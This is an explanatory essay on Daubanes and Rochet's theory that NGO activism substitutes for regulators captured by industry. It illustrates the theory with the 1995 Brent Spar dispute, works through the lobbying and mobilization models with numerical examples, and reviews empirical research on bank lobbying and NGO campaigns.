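# NGO activism as a substitute for regulators captured by industry

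## Captured regulators, activist campaigns and the Brent Spar dispute

Governments usually control hazardous industrial projects through a regulator, a ministry or agency that examines a company's plan and approves or rejects it. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs), such as environmental groups and consumer associations, sometimes campaign against a project that the regulator has already approved, and the company may then give way even though no law requires it to. The economists Julien Daubanes and Jean-Charles Rochet have developed a theory of when this happens and when it benefits society. They assume that an industry can gain enough influence over its regulator to win approval for harmful projects. They presented the theory in two working papers, *Activists versus Captured Regulators* (2013) and *A Theory of NGO Activism* (2016), and a journal article, *The Rise of NGO Activism* (2019).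 Both working papers use the 1995 dispute over the Brent Spar as an example.

### The dispute of 1995

The Brent Spar was a 14,500-tonne floating oil storage buoy in the North Sea that its joint owners, Shell and Exxon, no longer needed. Shell proposed to sink it in the Atlantic, in about 2,300 metres of water north-west of the Hebrides. According to Ragnar Lofstedt, a specialist in environmental strategy at the University of Surrey, Shell applied for a licence in early 1995 based on a three-year study that cost £1 million. He says the British government notified other European states and issued the licence after none of them replied within the sixty days allowed.

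Greenpeace activists boarded the buoy on 30 April. In June a boycott of Shell petrol stations spread across continental Europe. In Germany, where the protest was strongest, unknown attackers fire-bombed two stations and shot at a third. Lofstedt put the fall in sales at Shell's 1,700 German stations at 10 to 20 per cent over ten days. Greenpeace's retrospective, *Brent Spar* (2016), claims a loss of about 50 per cent, but Lofstedt's figure is safer because it comes from an outsider. Shell called off the sinking on 20 June, hours before it was due to take place. The British government had defended the plan to the end, and the prime minister, John Major, publicly called the company "wimps", as the historian Claudia Hacke (2023) recounts.

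Four days before Shell gave way, Greenpeace wrongly announced that more than 5,500 tonnes of oil remained on board. Its sampling equipment had stuck in a pipe and never reached the storage tank, and in September the head of Greenpeace UK apologised to Shell by letter, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Greenpeace Admits Error Against Shell* (1995). Shell had meanwhile hired Det Norske Veritas (DNV), a Norwegian certification body, to make an inventory. DNV found between 74 and 103 tonnes of oil, where Shell had estimated 53, according to The Independent's *'Glaring error' on Brent Spar toxic waste*. Greenpeace's figure was therefore more than fifty times too high, and Shell's was between a quarter and a half too low. DNV also thought, but had yet to confirm, that the buoy might hold up to eight kilograms of PCBs, a group of persistent toxic chemicals, where Shell had estimated less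 than twenty grams. Shell paid for the inventory, but Greenpeace also accepted its findings.

The two working papers differ slightly from these figures and from each other. The 2016 paper contrasts 5,000 tons with a true quantity of 50. The 2013 paper gives 5,500 and 50 tons, and mentions later audits that found 75 to 100. It also calls Shell's estimate accurate, which somewhat overstates its precision, though the estimate was certainly of the right order of magnitude.

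### Whether the campaign did harm

Daubanes and Rochet read the case as a mistake by activists, whose pressure led Shell to switch to an option that turned out worse than the one the regulator had approved. The evidence on this one buoy largely supports them. Mark Huxham and David Sumner interviewed eight of the leading protagonists, three of them from Greenpeace, for *Emotion, Science and Rationality* (1999), and none thought the immediate environmental impact of the sinking important. An independent group of scientists and engineers, convened at the energy minister's request, judged in 1996 that deep-sea disposal would have had a small global impact and local effects within a few square kilometres, but declined to endorse or reject the practice, Times Higher Education reported. Dismantling on land cost £41 million. According to edie's *Shell questions the environmental and financial costs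 of dismantling Brent Spar*, it also used more energy than it saved, although Shell's studies had suggested it might produce a net saving.

The oil estimate, however, cannot have started the boycott. If the boycott lasted ten days, as Lofstedt says, it was already under way when Greenpeace published the estimate on 16 June. Greenpeace's declared objection was to the precedent, and Huxham and Sumner found that worry sensible. Shell wanted to keep the option of deep-sea disposal for up to fifty installations in British waters, and after licensing the Brent Spar's disposal the government was about to relax its guidelines. It could hardly do so after the campaign, and in 1998 the countries of the OSPAR Commission, which protects the north-east Atlantic, banned the dumping of steel installations at sea. A verdict on the campaign therefore depends on whether one considers only the Brent Spar or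 the rule for all such installations, since the small harm from sinking one buoy does not settle what the general rule should be.

It is less clear that the public boycotted Shell over a precedent. The marine biologist Anthony Rice, who had sat on the independent group, accepted in *The beached buoy* that the oil figure was an honest mistake. But he thought that talk of radioactivity, heavy metals and PCBs had swayed people far more than any principle about the sea, and he called this a subtle kind of dishonesty. A campaign with a defensible aim can still win support through a misleading picture of the risk.

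### Regulatory capture

Activists look like a poor substitute for a regulator. A regulator has experts and the legal power to demand information, whereas Greenpeace had to occupy the Brent Spar to take a sample, which it then took from the wrong place. Campaigns also use money and effort, and they may target a project that deserved its approval. Why, then, would a society rely on activists when a regulator could have settled the matter first?

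Daubanes and Rochet argue that companies will always have some influence on their regulators, and that direct action by the public can best counterbalance it. This problem is usually called regulatory capture, in which a regulator favours the industry it supervises over the public it ought to protect. George Stigler set out the classic economic version of the idea in 1971, arguing that industries seek out regulation and bend it to their own benefit. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole later modelled how capture can happen. In their model, a legislature that lacks the expertise to judge a company's conduct delegates the task to an expert agency, which may then collude with the company. Daubanes and Rochet use a simpler model, in which the regulator sees the harm correctly but gives the company's profit too much weight.

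Capture is easier to allege than to prove. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), ask anyone alleging it to say what the public interest required and to show that the industry deliberately shifted policy away from that and towards its own wishes. Neither heavy lobbying nor a disaster is enough by itself to meet this standard. Daubanes and Rochet cite three catastrophes that in their view exposed capture or industry influence: the 2008 financial crisis, the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. The examples are plausible, but a regulator can also fail through ignorance or lack of staff.

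The Brent Spar dispute offers only weak evidence of capture. The oil industry had lobbied for years to be allowed offshore disposal, and the government relied heavily on information from Shell. Huxham and Sumner note that nobody made a full independent inventory before the approval, although according to the 2013 working paper, several outside studies confirmed Shell's figure. In the Commons in July 1995, the MP Roseanna Cunningham objected that only two of the fourteen reports Shell had given the ministry dealt with disposal on land (Hansard, 1995). A week later, another member asked whether the government had ordered independent sampling of the contents. In a written answer, the minister cited independent surveys "which enabled Shell to assess the contents" (Hansard, 1995). The scientists who reviewed the affair in 1996 also complained that much of the documentation had been classified,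 so other researchers could not check it.

This shows that the regulator depended on Shell for its facts, but not that it sacrificed the public to the company, because the facts were roughly right and most independent scientists who commented agreed with the conclusion. Daubanes and Rochet in effect concede this, since their argument relies on a hypothetical case in which Shell chose a harmful method and Greenpeace measured the oil correctly. A captured regulator would have approved that plan anyway, and only a boycott, or the regulator's fear of one, would have stopped it. The benefit of activism in their theory comes from this hypothetical case, while the real dispute shows what activists can do to a company and how badly they can misjudge a project.

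### From courts to regulators

The vulnerability of regulators is a problem for an older argument, in which regulators were the remedy for courts that powerful companies could subvert. Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer asked in 2003 why the United States came to rely on public regulation, around the turn of the twentieth century, for harms that people had previously taken to court. They argued that a railway or an oil trust facing ruinous damages had far more reason than a small firm facing a modest claim to corrupt a judge or spend years wearing down the plaintiff. As companies grew, courts therefore became easier to subvert than regulators. Glaeser and Shleifer did not think this held everywhere, because regulation may simply breed corruption where the state enforces its laws poorly.

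Daubanes and Rochet extend this account to the second half of the twentieth century. They suggest that projects grew so large and valuable that it became profitable for companies to influence regulators as well, because the cost of that influence did not rise to match. Activist groups then took up part of the regulators' work, while the regulators went on approving and rejecting projects as before. The internet helped the activists by making it easier to learn about a project and rouse the public against it.

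The claim that activism rose because regulators were weak is a historical conjecture. The two economists point to a 2015 survey in which 65 per cent of Americans said they trusted NGOs and 41 per cent said they trusted the federal government, but a trust survey measures what people believe about regulators and provides little evidence of how regulators behave. The abstract of the published 2019 article says only that the rise of activism "might be related" to the weakness of regulators.

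### Private politics and its rival, lobbying

The political economist David Baron named the activists' method "private politics" in papers published in 2001 and 2003. The term means trying to change a company's conduct by pressing the company directly, usually through boycotts and hostile publicity, without going through law or government. In public politics, activists lobby ministers, legislators or officials for a rule that binds the company. Baron thought that activist groups were increasingly choosing private politics over public politics.

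In several of the 2016 working paper's examples, as in the Brent Spar dispute, a company gave up something the authorities permitted. In 2013 Starbucks offered to pay taxes that it did not legally owe. In 2015 Dunkin' Donuts stopped using potentially toxic nanoparticles that the US Food and Drug Administration allowed. Economists call such steps self-regulation, meaning that a company restricts its own conduct, willingly or not, without a legal duty to do so.

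Paul Gilding, a former head of Greenpeace, told the *New York Times* in June 2001 that lobbying the government "takes forever and can easily be counter-lobbied by corporations". Smart activists, he said, started instead with drivers at the pump. The drivers would press the petrol stations, the station owners would press the oil companies, and the companies would press governments. As a result of this approach, he could cite the departure of Shell and BP Amoco from the industry lobby that was dismissing climate change.

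Gilding's chain ends with governments, so he saw attacking companies as partly an indirect way to influence public policy. While drivers boycotted Shell in 1995, Greenpeace also lobbied European environment ministers, and the German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, took the matter up with Major. Nobody can say exactly how much of Shell's retreat came from lost sales and how much from disputes between governments. In Daubanes and Rochet's theory, activists act only on the company, not through governments, which makes the mechanism easier to study but somewhat simpler than the Brent Spar campaign that illustrates it.

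They support Gilding's point about counter-lobbying by comparing spending. Between 2002 and 2014, US-based companies spent more than $36 billion on lobbying and US-based NGOs spent $2.3 billion, a ratio of nearly sixteen to one. The figures, in constant 2014 dollars, come from the Center for Responsive Politics, a research group that compiles the legally required disclosures of federal lobbying.

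These data have no official category for activist NGOs, so Daubanes and Rochet constructed one by adding the lobbying spending of all non-profit organisations to all spending on issues over which NGOs tend to oppose industry: human rights, the environment, foreign and defence policy, gun control, women's issues and other miscellaneous issues. The total includes non-profits that lobby for their own funding and have no dispute with a company, so the true sum available for opposing industry in Washington was probably less than $2.3 billion.

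The corporate total is just as broad. It includes lobbying for contracts and tax breaks, and lobbying by companies against one another, so the ratio doesn't mean that companies spend sixteen dollars promoting harmful projects for every dollar spent to stop them. Neither total includes what NGOs spend on the campaigns themselves. The comparison does support Gilding's narrower claim. An activist group that lobbies the government can expect the industry to outspend it many times over, but money gives a company less protection against customers who can fill up at another station.

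## How lobbying gets a harmful project approved

Outspending activists in Washington benefits an industry only if lobbying changes what officials decide, and Daubanes and Rochet assume that it does. They first model a company and a regulator, then add activists. The formulas below follow their July 2016 working paper. Their 2019 article keeps the two main results, which are how biased a regulator must be to approve a harmful project and when lobbying is profitable.

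### The regulator's decision

A company wants to carry out a project of size q. The project earns the company a profit of v per unit of size, or vq in total, and imposes an external cost of cq on everyone else. The cost per unit, c, is low (cL, less than v) with probability pL, in which case the project is good because the profit exceeds the harm. It is high (cH, more than v) with probability pH, in which case the project is bad. The company would go ahead in either case, since it keeps the profit and others bear the harm.

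The regulator is an expert who observes c and then approves or rejects the project. An unbiased regulator would subtract the external cost from the profit and approve if the result was not negative. Lobbying distorts this calculation. Before anyone knows whether the project is good or bad, the industry spends an amount e on lobbying, and the regulator then gives profit an extra weight of α = e/i. The cost of influence, i, is what the industry must pay to raise that weight by one unit. The regulator now approves the project if

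(1 + α)vq − cq ≥ 0.

A good project passes this test without any lobbying. A bad project passes only if α is at least

(cH − v)/v,

which is the amount by which the harm exceeds the profit, divided by the profit. To create that much bias, the industry has to spend i(cH − v)/v. The money is wasted if the project turns out to be good, because the regulator would have approved it anyway, so the expected gain from lobbying is only pH·vq. Lobbying pays if this gain at least covers the spending, that is, if

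i/q ≤ pH·v²/(cH − v).

The profit rate v is squared because a more profitable project both needs less bias to get approved and brings the industry more money once it is.

In an invented example, a project earns 100 (v = 1, q = 100) and does harm of 20 if it is good (cL = 0.2) or 180 if it is bad (cH = 1.8). The chance that it is bad is 0.3. The regulator will approve the bad project if it counts each unit of profit as 1.8 units, so the bias needed is 0.8, which costs 0.8i. The expected gain from lobbying is 0.3 × 100 = 30, so lobbying pays as long as i is no higher than 37.5.

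Daubanes and Rochet measure welfare as expected profit minus expected external cost and lobbying spending. Without lobbying, only the good project goes ahead, and welfare is 0.7 × 80 = 56. With lobbying, the bad project goes ahead too, which brings an expected loss of 0.3 × 80 = 24 and reduces welfare to 32 before lobbying spending is subtracted. If i is 25, the industry spends 20 and welfare falls to 12. The industry gains 10, while society as a whole, including the industry, loses 44. If i is 10, the industry spends 8 and welfare is 24.

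The formula also implies that very harmful projects are harder to get approved than moderately harmful ones. If cH were 3 instead of 1.8, the bias needed would be 2, and lobbying would be worthwhile only if i was 15 or less. This is slightly at odds with the disasters that Daubanes and Rochet cite as signs of capture, such as Fukushima and the Deepwater Horizon spill. The two can be reconciled if c is the harm a regulator should have expected when it approved the project, since a small chance of an enormous accident may amount to only moderate expected harm.

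The result would also hold if the company already knew when it lobbied that its project was bad. It would then compare the cost of lobbying with the whole profit of 100 rather than with an expected gain of 30. In the example, lobbying would be profitable for any i up to 125.

### Why size matters

The bias needed does not depend on the project's size, q, because profit and harm grow in the same proportion. A larger project therefore costs no more to push through than a small one, but it earns more. If i is 25, the industry must spend 20, so lobbying is worthwhile only for projects larger than about 67. A project of size 50 has an expected gain of 15, while one of size 100 has an expected gain of 30.

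The two economists use this reasoning to claim that regulators became more vulnerable as industrial projects grew. They point out that the Deepwater Horizon rig was drilling the deepest oil well in history and that Fukushima Daiichi was one of the world's fifteen largest power stations. These examples show that projects had become very large, but the argument also requires the cost of influence to have grown more slowly than the projects, and the economists offer little direct evidence of that. A large project may attract more scrutiny from journalists and other officials, which would make its regulator harder to sway. If i rose in proportion to q, size would make no difference.

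Consistent with the prediction, Gibson Brandon and Padovani (2011) found in *The determinants of banks lobbying activities* that larger banks were more likely to lobby. But this finding concerns the size of banks rather than projects, and large banks may lobby more simply because they can more easily afford permanent lobbyists.

### When influence becomes more expensive

An obvious response to capture is to make regulators harder to influence, which means raising i in the model. In the example, this helps only if i rises above 37.5.

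| Cost of influence (i) | Lobbying spending | Bad project approved? | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | Yes | 24 |
| 25 | 20 | Yes | 12 |
| 35 | 28 | Yes | 4 |
| 40 | 0 | No | 56 |

As long as lobbying is profitable, a higher i makes the industry spend more to obtain the same approval, so a reform that raises i but leaves lobbying profitable does more harm than no reform. Once lobbying is no longer profitable, the spending stops and welfare returns to 56.

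That conclusion depends on treating all lobbying spending as a loss to society. Some of it is arguably a transfer, since the industry's money becomes the lobbyists' income. If all of it were a transfer, welfare would stay at 32 until lobbying stopped, so a weak reform would be useless but not harmful.

Daubanes and Rochet apply the argument to the Dodd–Frank Act, the 2010 American law that tightened financial regulation after the crisis and created new agencies. They cite Gibson Brandon and Padovani's finding that the stronger regulation led banks to lobby more. They would expect this if the act made influence more expensive but not enough to deter it, and they conclude that the act did not go far enough.

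But Gibson Brandon and Padovani report that lobbying rose after the announcement of the bill only among banks with higher trading revenues. A later version of the study, by Gibson Brandon and Odabasioglu, found a rise among banks with higher revenues from trading and securitization, which means packaging loans into securities and selling them to investors. These banks may have lobbied more because they had more to lose from the new rules. If so, the increase doesn't show whether officials had become harder to influence. The later study also found that banks with higher trading revenues lobbied significantly more during the Trump presidency, which high stakes can explain more easily than a general tightening of regulation can.

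### What bank lobbying achieved

The model assumes that money buys leniency from regulators. Daubanes and Rochet support this mainly with research on American banks around the 2008 financial crisis. In one paper they cite, *A Fistful of Dollars*, International Monetary Fund economists Igan, Mishra and Tressel (2011) combined lobbying disclosures with data on about 90 per cent of American mortgage lending, covering almost 9,000 lenders in 378 metropolitan areas. Because the disclosures name the bills that lobbyists worked on, they could identify lobbying on mortgage lending and securitization.

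They found that lenders who lobbied on these issues made riskier loans. Their average ratio of loan size to borrower's income was 0.15 higher than other lenders', about 8 per cent of the overall average of 1.97. The comparison controlled for the lender's size and market share, its applicants' income and local conditions in each year. Lobbying on unrelated financial matters, such as money laundering, was not associated with higher ratios, so a general tendency to lobby does not explain the pattern. In states with a law against predatory lending, the lobbying lenders tightened their lending more than others did. In 2008, more borrowers fell behind on their payments in the areas where lobbying lenders had expanded fastest.

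Igan and colleagues do not call this a causal effect, because risky lenders may have been more likely to lobby. Their data also cover only what lenders did, not why an official or legislator made a particular decision. They report that 93 per cent of the federal bills promoting tighter regulation between 1999 and 2006 never became law, but most bills in Congress fail.

*The Political Economy of the Subprime Mortgage Credit Expansion* (Mian, Sufi and Trebbi, 2013) examined more than 700 votes in the US House of Representatives on housing and subprime lending (loans to people with poor credit records). For each vote, it tested whether campaign contributions from the mortgage industry predicted how members voted. They did so to a statistically significant degree in 3 per cent of the votes in 1995–96 and in around 20 per cent in 2003–04. Chance alone would produce about 5 per cent. Contributions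 from the rest of the financial industry showed no such trend.

The same study makes it harder to blame capture alone. The share of subprime borrowers in a member's district predicted 30 per cent of the votes in 1997–98 and around 70 per cent in 2003–04, so voters seem to have mattered more often than donors. The American Dream Downpayment Act of 2003, which Igan and colleagues count as promoting lax lending, helped poorer families buy homes and passed the House without objection. A politician who supported easy credit could please both lenders and many constituents.

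Mian and colleagues counted how often contributions predicted a vote, but not whether they predicted support for looser or tighter rules. The contributions averaged only about $3,300 per district in each two-year Congress, and the economists treat them as a sign of the industry's interest in a politician. They call their evidence "suggestive". Money may have changed votes, or it may have helped politicians who already favoured subprime lending win elections.

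This research also differs from the model in that members of Congress write laws, whereas the agency in the model applies them to a particular project. Daubanes and Rochet acknowledge that lawmakers would require a slightly different model. A study of American banks published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is closer to their model because it covers bank supervisors. Its author estimates that lobbying reduced a bank's probability of receiving a severe enforcement action by 44.7 per cent, and that each additional year of lobbying experience reduced it by 11.4 per cent. Banks choose whether to lobby, so these estimates depend on how well the author separated the effect of lobbying from other differences between banks. Still, the study is the most direct support for the assumption that lobbying makes a regulator more lenient.

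### Lobbying as information

A rival view is that lobbyists influence officials by giving them information they need. A company usually understands its project better than anyone in government does, and even a biased advocate may reveal useful facts. On this view, lobbying could improve a regulator's decisions, and a regulator who became more lenient after hearing from a company might have learned that the project was safer than it looked.

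The evidence on banks is inconclusive. Igan and colleagues think that lobbying did more than spread information, but they could not firmly establish that lenders were seeking special favours. As they point out, a lender who honestly underestimated the risk of a crash would also have lobbied against tighter rules, believing they would prevent sound loans. The Cato study gives somewhat stronger grounds for suspicion, because the lobbying banks in it had a 12 per cent higher risk of default. If those banks had escaped penalties by showing supervisors that they were sound, one would not expect them to be riskier than the others.

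Daubanes and Rochet reply that the informational view suits courts and lawmakers better than regulators, whom governments choose for their expertise. Their model assumes this expertise. In the April 2016 version, only the regulator observes the external cost, so a lobbyist has nothing to teach it. But the reply weakens their use of the congressional evidence, because it implies that lobbying is more likely to inform Congress than a regulator.

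It also assumes regulators know more than they often do. American agencies must publish proposed rules and consider comments from companies and the public before finalizing them, as Equitable Growth's *Can the financial benefit of lobbying be quantified?* explains. This is partly to hold agencies accountable, but it also lets them learn things they did not know. Even a regulator with the expertise to judge a company's data may have no other source for it, as when the British government relied on Shell's inventory of the Brent Spar. If the company understated the harm, an unbiased regulator could approve a bad project, and making influence more expensive would not prevent that.

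## How activists can stop a project the regulator has approved

When a regulator gives a company's profit too much weight and approves a bad project, an activist group may still be able to stop it. In Daubanes and Rochet's model, the group has no legal power over the company, so it must threaten the company with losses larger than the project's profit. They took this part of the model from David Baron. His 2012 version assumed that activists know exactly how harmful a project is and want what is best for society, but Daubanes and Rochet dropped both assumptions. The formulas below again follow their July 2016 working paper.

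After the regulator approves the project, the activist group gets a rough indication of how harmful the project is and decides whether to mobilize, which means visibly preparing a campaign by assigning staff, setting money aside and publicizing the issue. The company sees these preparations and either abandons the project or continues. If it continues, the group launches its campaign, and the company can still concede once it knows how much damage the campaign is doing.

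In a 2004 dispute with Citigroup, the Rainforest Action Network, an American environmental group, first committed staff and money and publicized the issue, then demanded that the bank tighten its environmental standards for lending. It later urged Citigroup's cardholders to cut up their cards and mail them to the bank.

Activists sometimes step in before the regulator has decided, as they did over fracking and the Keystone XL oil pipeline. Daubanes and Rochet accept that their model would need some changes to cover such cases.

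### What makes a company give up

The easiest way to see what each side will do is to start at the end. Suppose the group has mobilized with intensity m, which costs it γm, and the company has continued anyway. The campaign now does the company a random amount of harm h, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and m. If the company holds out, it earns vq − h. If it concedes, it loses the profit and still suffers a share ω of the harm, because its reputation does not recover at once. It therefore concedes only if

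h ≥ vq/(1 − ω).

The project in the running example earns 100. If ω is 0.5, the company concedes only when the harm reaches 200. If ω were 0.2, it would concede at 125. Lasting damage makes a company less willing to concede during a campaign, because it saves less by conceding.

Before the campaign starts, the company can still walk away with neither profit nor harm. If ω is at least 1/2, it will never concede later to a campaign small enough to leave it in doubt now. It therefore compares zero with vq − m/2, where m/2 is the average harm, and gives up if

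m ≥ 2vq.

In the example, the group must mobilize with an intensity of 200 for the average harm of 100 to cancel the profit. If γ is 0.2, this costs the group 40.

If ω is below 1/2, the company has more reason to wait, because it can see how the campaign goes and withdraw with fairly little loss if the campaign goes badly for it. The mobilization the group must threaten then rises to vq/√(ω(1 − ω)). In the example, that is 250 if ω is 0.2 and 333 if ω is 0.1. Lasting damage therefore helps activists before a campaign by making the company more willing to abandon the project, although it makes concessions less likely afterwards.

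The threat is credible because the group has already paid for its mobilization and the campaign is assumed to cost nothing more. That assumption favors activists. Real campaigns have running costs, and a company may decide to wait if it expects its opponents to run out of money or volunteers.

The model also sets no limit on what a group can spend. The required mobilization grows in proportion to the project's size, so a project ten times as large would cost the group 400 to stop. A group with a fixed budget may be able to stop a medium-sized bad project but not a huge one.

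### Why campaigns should be rare

If ω is at least 1/2, no campaign takes place. A mobilization below 2vq changes nothing because the company goes ahead with the project anyway, and a mobilization above 2vq wastes money. The group therefore either mobilizes just enough to make the company give up or doesn't mobilize at all.

A lower ω gives the group a third option. It can mobilize too little to make the company give up at once and hope that the campaign turns out to be damaging enough. Let B be what the group thinks it would gain by stopping the project, and let ĥ be the harm at which the company concedes. The project survives the campaign with probability ĥ/m, so the gamble costs the group an expected

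Bĥ/m + γm.

The best choice of m reduces this cost to 2√(γĥB). Doing nothing costs the group B, so gambling is better only if B is more than 4γĥ. Forcing the company to give up at once costs γvq/√(ω(1 − ω)), and gambling costs less only if B is less than γĥ(1 − ω)/(4ω). Both conditions can hold only if (1 − ω)/ω is more than 16, which means ω is below 1/17, or about 6 per cent. A group that cares little about the project does better to stay out, and one that cares a great deal does better to force the company to give up. Gambling is the best choice only for a group in between, and only if a concession removes nearly all the damage.

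Daubanes and Rochet give the same proof in the online appendix to their 2019 article. They assume that ω is at least 1/17, arguing that companies greatly fear for their reputations and cannot insure them. In their view, the campaigns people hear about are only "the tip of the iceberg", because far more companies give in to a mobilization before any campaign starts. If so, a count of boycotts would understate activists' influence.

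In the best-known cases, companies conceded after a campaign, which the model rules out. Daubanes and Rochet acknowledge that Citigroup, Starbucks and Dunkin' Donuts did this, and Shell did too. It seems unlikely that all four expected the damage to disappear as soon as they conceded. A simpler explanation is that companies and activists often disagree about how much harm a campaign will do. Shell, for example, may not have expected so many German drivers to buy their fuel elsewhere. In the model, both sides know the range of possible harm exactly, so they have little to gain from a fight.

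Quiet influence is also hard to verify. In 2003, the Rainforest Action Network and Global Exchange began calling on Ford to make its cars much more fuel-efficient. Daubanes and Rochet count this mobilization as successful and credit it with Ford's 2007 decision to develop hybrid vehicles, but Ford had already started selling a hybrid in 2004. Ford also had a commercial reason to act regardless of the activists, since the groups themselves had pointed out that Americans who wanted an efficient hybrid had to buy a Japanese car.

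### When a group decides to act

The activists in the model differ from an unbiased regulator in two ways. They discount the company's profit by a share β, their radicalism, and they have to pay for the mobilization. If they let the project go ahead, they value the result at (1 − β)vq minus the harm they expect. If they stop it, they lose γηvq, where η is the required mobilization divided by vq, so η is 2 whenever ω is at least 1/2. They act if the harm they expect per unit of project size is at least

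(1 + γη − β)v.

Costly mobilization raises this threshold and radicalism lowers it. Suppose γ is 0.2, η is 2 and β is 0.2. The group counts the profit of 100 as 80 and would spend 40 to stop the project, so it acts if it expects harm of at least 120, or 1.2 per unit. Because the cost of acting more than offsets the group's radicalism, it tolerates a slightly harmful project that an ideal regulator would reject.

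If β were above 0.72, the threshold would fall below 0.68, which is the average harm across good and bad projects, and the group would oppose every project without examining any. If γ were above 0.5, the threshold would exceed 1.8, which is the harm of the bad project, and the group would do nothing even if it were certain that a project was bad. Daubanes and Rochet set both kinds of group aside as uninteresting because information would not change what they do.

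### Two kinds of mistake

The group does not observe the harm c, only a signal s, which equals c plus a random error. The typical size of the error depends on the project's opacity, σ. A sensible group uses Bayes' rule to combine the signal with what it already believed about how common bad projects are.

In the example, the group initially believes that a project has a 30 per cent chance of being bad. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with σ = 0.97 and the group receives a signal of 1.5. That signal is about 2.3 times as likely to come from a bad project as from a good one, which raises the chance that the project is bad to 50 per cent. The group now expects harm of about 1.0 per unit. This is below its threshold of 1.2, so it does nothing, even though the signal was well above the threshold. It acts only if the signal is at least about 1.8.

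A bad project produces a signal that high half the time, and a good project does so about 5 per cent of the time. The group therefore misses half the bad projects and attacks one good project in twenty. These rates change with opacity:

| Opacity (σ) | Signal needed | Bad projects stopped | Good projects stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.21 | 88% | 2% |
| 0.97 | 1.80 | 50% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 2.91 | 23% | 4% |
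| 2 | 4.40 | 10% | 2% |

The group stops fewer bad projects as projects become more opaque. Its mistaken attacks on good projects increase at first, peaking at a σ of about 0.97 in the example, and then decline because a group with very poor information is seldom sure enough to act. A company with a bad project always benefits from more secrecy, while a company with a good one is safest when outsiders know either a great deal about it or almost nothing.

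Almost one in five of the projects that the group stops would be good, even with an error rate of only 5 per cent, because the example has more than twice as many good projects as bad ones. If σ were 1.5, the share would be more than one in four, even though the group would act less often. Radicalism also raises the share. With β at 0.6 and σ back at 0.97, the group would stop 73 per cent of bad projects and 15 per cent of good ones, and about a third of the projects it stopped would be good.

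These figures apply only if the regulator approves everything. If the regulator approves only good projects, activists can infer from the approval that a project is good, and they never mobilize. In the model, activists can tell which kind of regulator they face because they observe how much the industry spends on lobbying. In practice, this may be the hardest thing for them to judge. A group that wrongly suspects capture will ignore an honest approval and attack some good projects for no benefit. The evidence that Shell had captured the British government was weak, so the licence for the Brent Spar deserved more weight than Greenpeace gave it.

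The calculation also requires activists to know how unreliable their information is. Greenpeace did not know in 1995 that its oil sample was faulty, so it had no reason to discount the result as heavily as it should have. Real activists may also overstate the harm more often than they understate it, because a group that depends on public support has more reason to check a reassuring finding than an alarming one.

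### Activists who take corporate money

Daubanes and Rochet define activist groups as independent of both public authorities and special interests, but many non-profit organisations accept money from companies. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) investigated the effects of this money in *Hall of Mirrors* by studying the comments that companies and non-profits submit when American federal agencies propose new rules. Agencies may trust a non-profit's comment more than a company's because they expect the two to have different interests.

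The economists collected comments from 2003 to 2016 and matched them with tax records of donations by corporate foundations. Their sample contained 892 large companies, which submitted about 16,000 comments, and 11,002 non-profits, which submitted about 52,000. All the non-profits had received a grant from at least one of the foundations.

In the year after a company's foundation gave money to a non-profit, the two were 76 per cent more likely to comment on the same rule, even after allowing for the fact that some companies and non-profits always have similar interests. Their comments were also more alike than other pairs of comments on the same rule, and most alike just after a donation. The agency's explanation of the final rule was closer to the company's comment if a non-profit that had recently received the company's money also commented.

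Bertrand and colleagues offer two interpretations. A non-profit may change its comments in return for money, or a company may give money to a non-profit that already agrees with it and could not otherwise afford to take part. They consider the second less harmful, but note that an agency unaware of the donation will still mistake the comment for independent support. They doubt that companies could often time their donations precisely enough to coincide with such agreement, but their data cannot rule it out.

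Individual cases make the first interpretation plausible for at least some groups. After the Coca-Cola Foundation gave $1 million to an association of children's dentists, the association stopped describing soft drinks as a significant factor in tooth decay and called the evidence unclear. Electricity companies gave money to local chapters of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and then asked them to support rules that favoured fossil fuels. The NAACP's national office later denounced the practice.

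The study covers attempts to influence regulators, so it does not directly measure whether corporate money stops a group from campaigning against a company. A group that keeps quiet leaves no comment to analyse. The most frequent commenter among the grant recipients was the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, so receiving a grant does not prove dependence. However, the data omit donations that companies make directly rather than through a foundation, which are even harder to trace.

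Daubanes and Rochet assume that β is never negative, meaning that activists never give profit more weight than an unbiased observer would. Without that assumption, the model can also describe a company that captures the activists as well as the regulator. If donations led the group in the example to count each unit of profit as 1.5 units, its threshold would rise to 1.9 and it would never oppose the bad project.

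### What activists want from a campaign

Even a group that takes no corporate money has interests of its own, since it needs publicity to attract donors. In the January 2026 version of *NGO Activism*, Fioretti, Saint-Jean and Smith (2024) looked for such motives in the timing of 2,512 campaigns by 731 NGOs against 523 companies in the United States between 2010 and 2021.

Campaigns were five to six times as likely to start in the week of a company's annual shareholder meeting as at other times. That week is a good time to attract journalists, but by then it is hard to influence the meeting because most shareholders vote in advance. At Microsoft's 2023 meeting, for example, shareholders had cast more than 85 per cent of the eligible votes beforehand.

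New groups benefited most from campaigning during the meeting. Negative news about the target rose clearly when a group was running one of its first three campaigns, but not when the group was more experienced. Among the 115 American NGOs whose finances the economists could examine, those founded after 2000 received more donations when they campaigned at the time of the meeting, while older ones did not. As groups gained experience, they tended to start campaigning earlier in the year.

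Campaigns held months before a shareholder meeting seem to have achieved more than later ones. Fioretti and colleagues studied shareholder resolutions on environmental and social issues. They counted a resolution as successful if it passed or if its sponsors withdrew it, which sponsors often do after the company makes a commitment. A campaign on the same issue two or six months before the meeting raised the chance of success by around 15 percentage points. A campaign three months before raised the share of votes in favour by nearly 7 percentage points, from a typical 24 per cent. Companies' environmental and social ratings also rose by about 2 per cent in the year after an early campaign by an experienced group.

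Campaigns two and six months before a meeting helped more than those in between, which is somewhat odd, so the exact months should not be taken too seriously. Groups also choose when to campaign, and may start early when they expect to win. To address this, the economists studied an annual ranking of fashion companies by transparency, which campaigners published around the anniversary of the 2013 Rana Plaza factory collapse in Bangladesh, regardless of when each company held its meeting. They report effects of similar size, though from only 97 companies.

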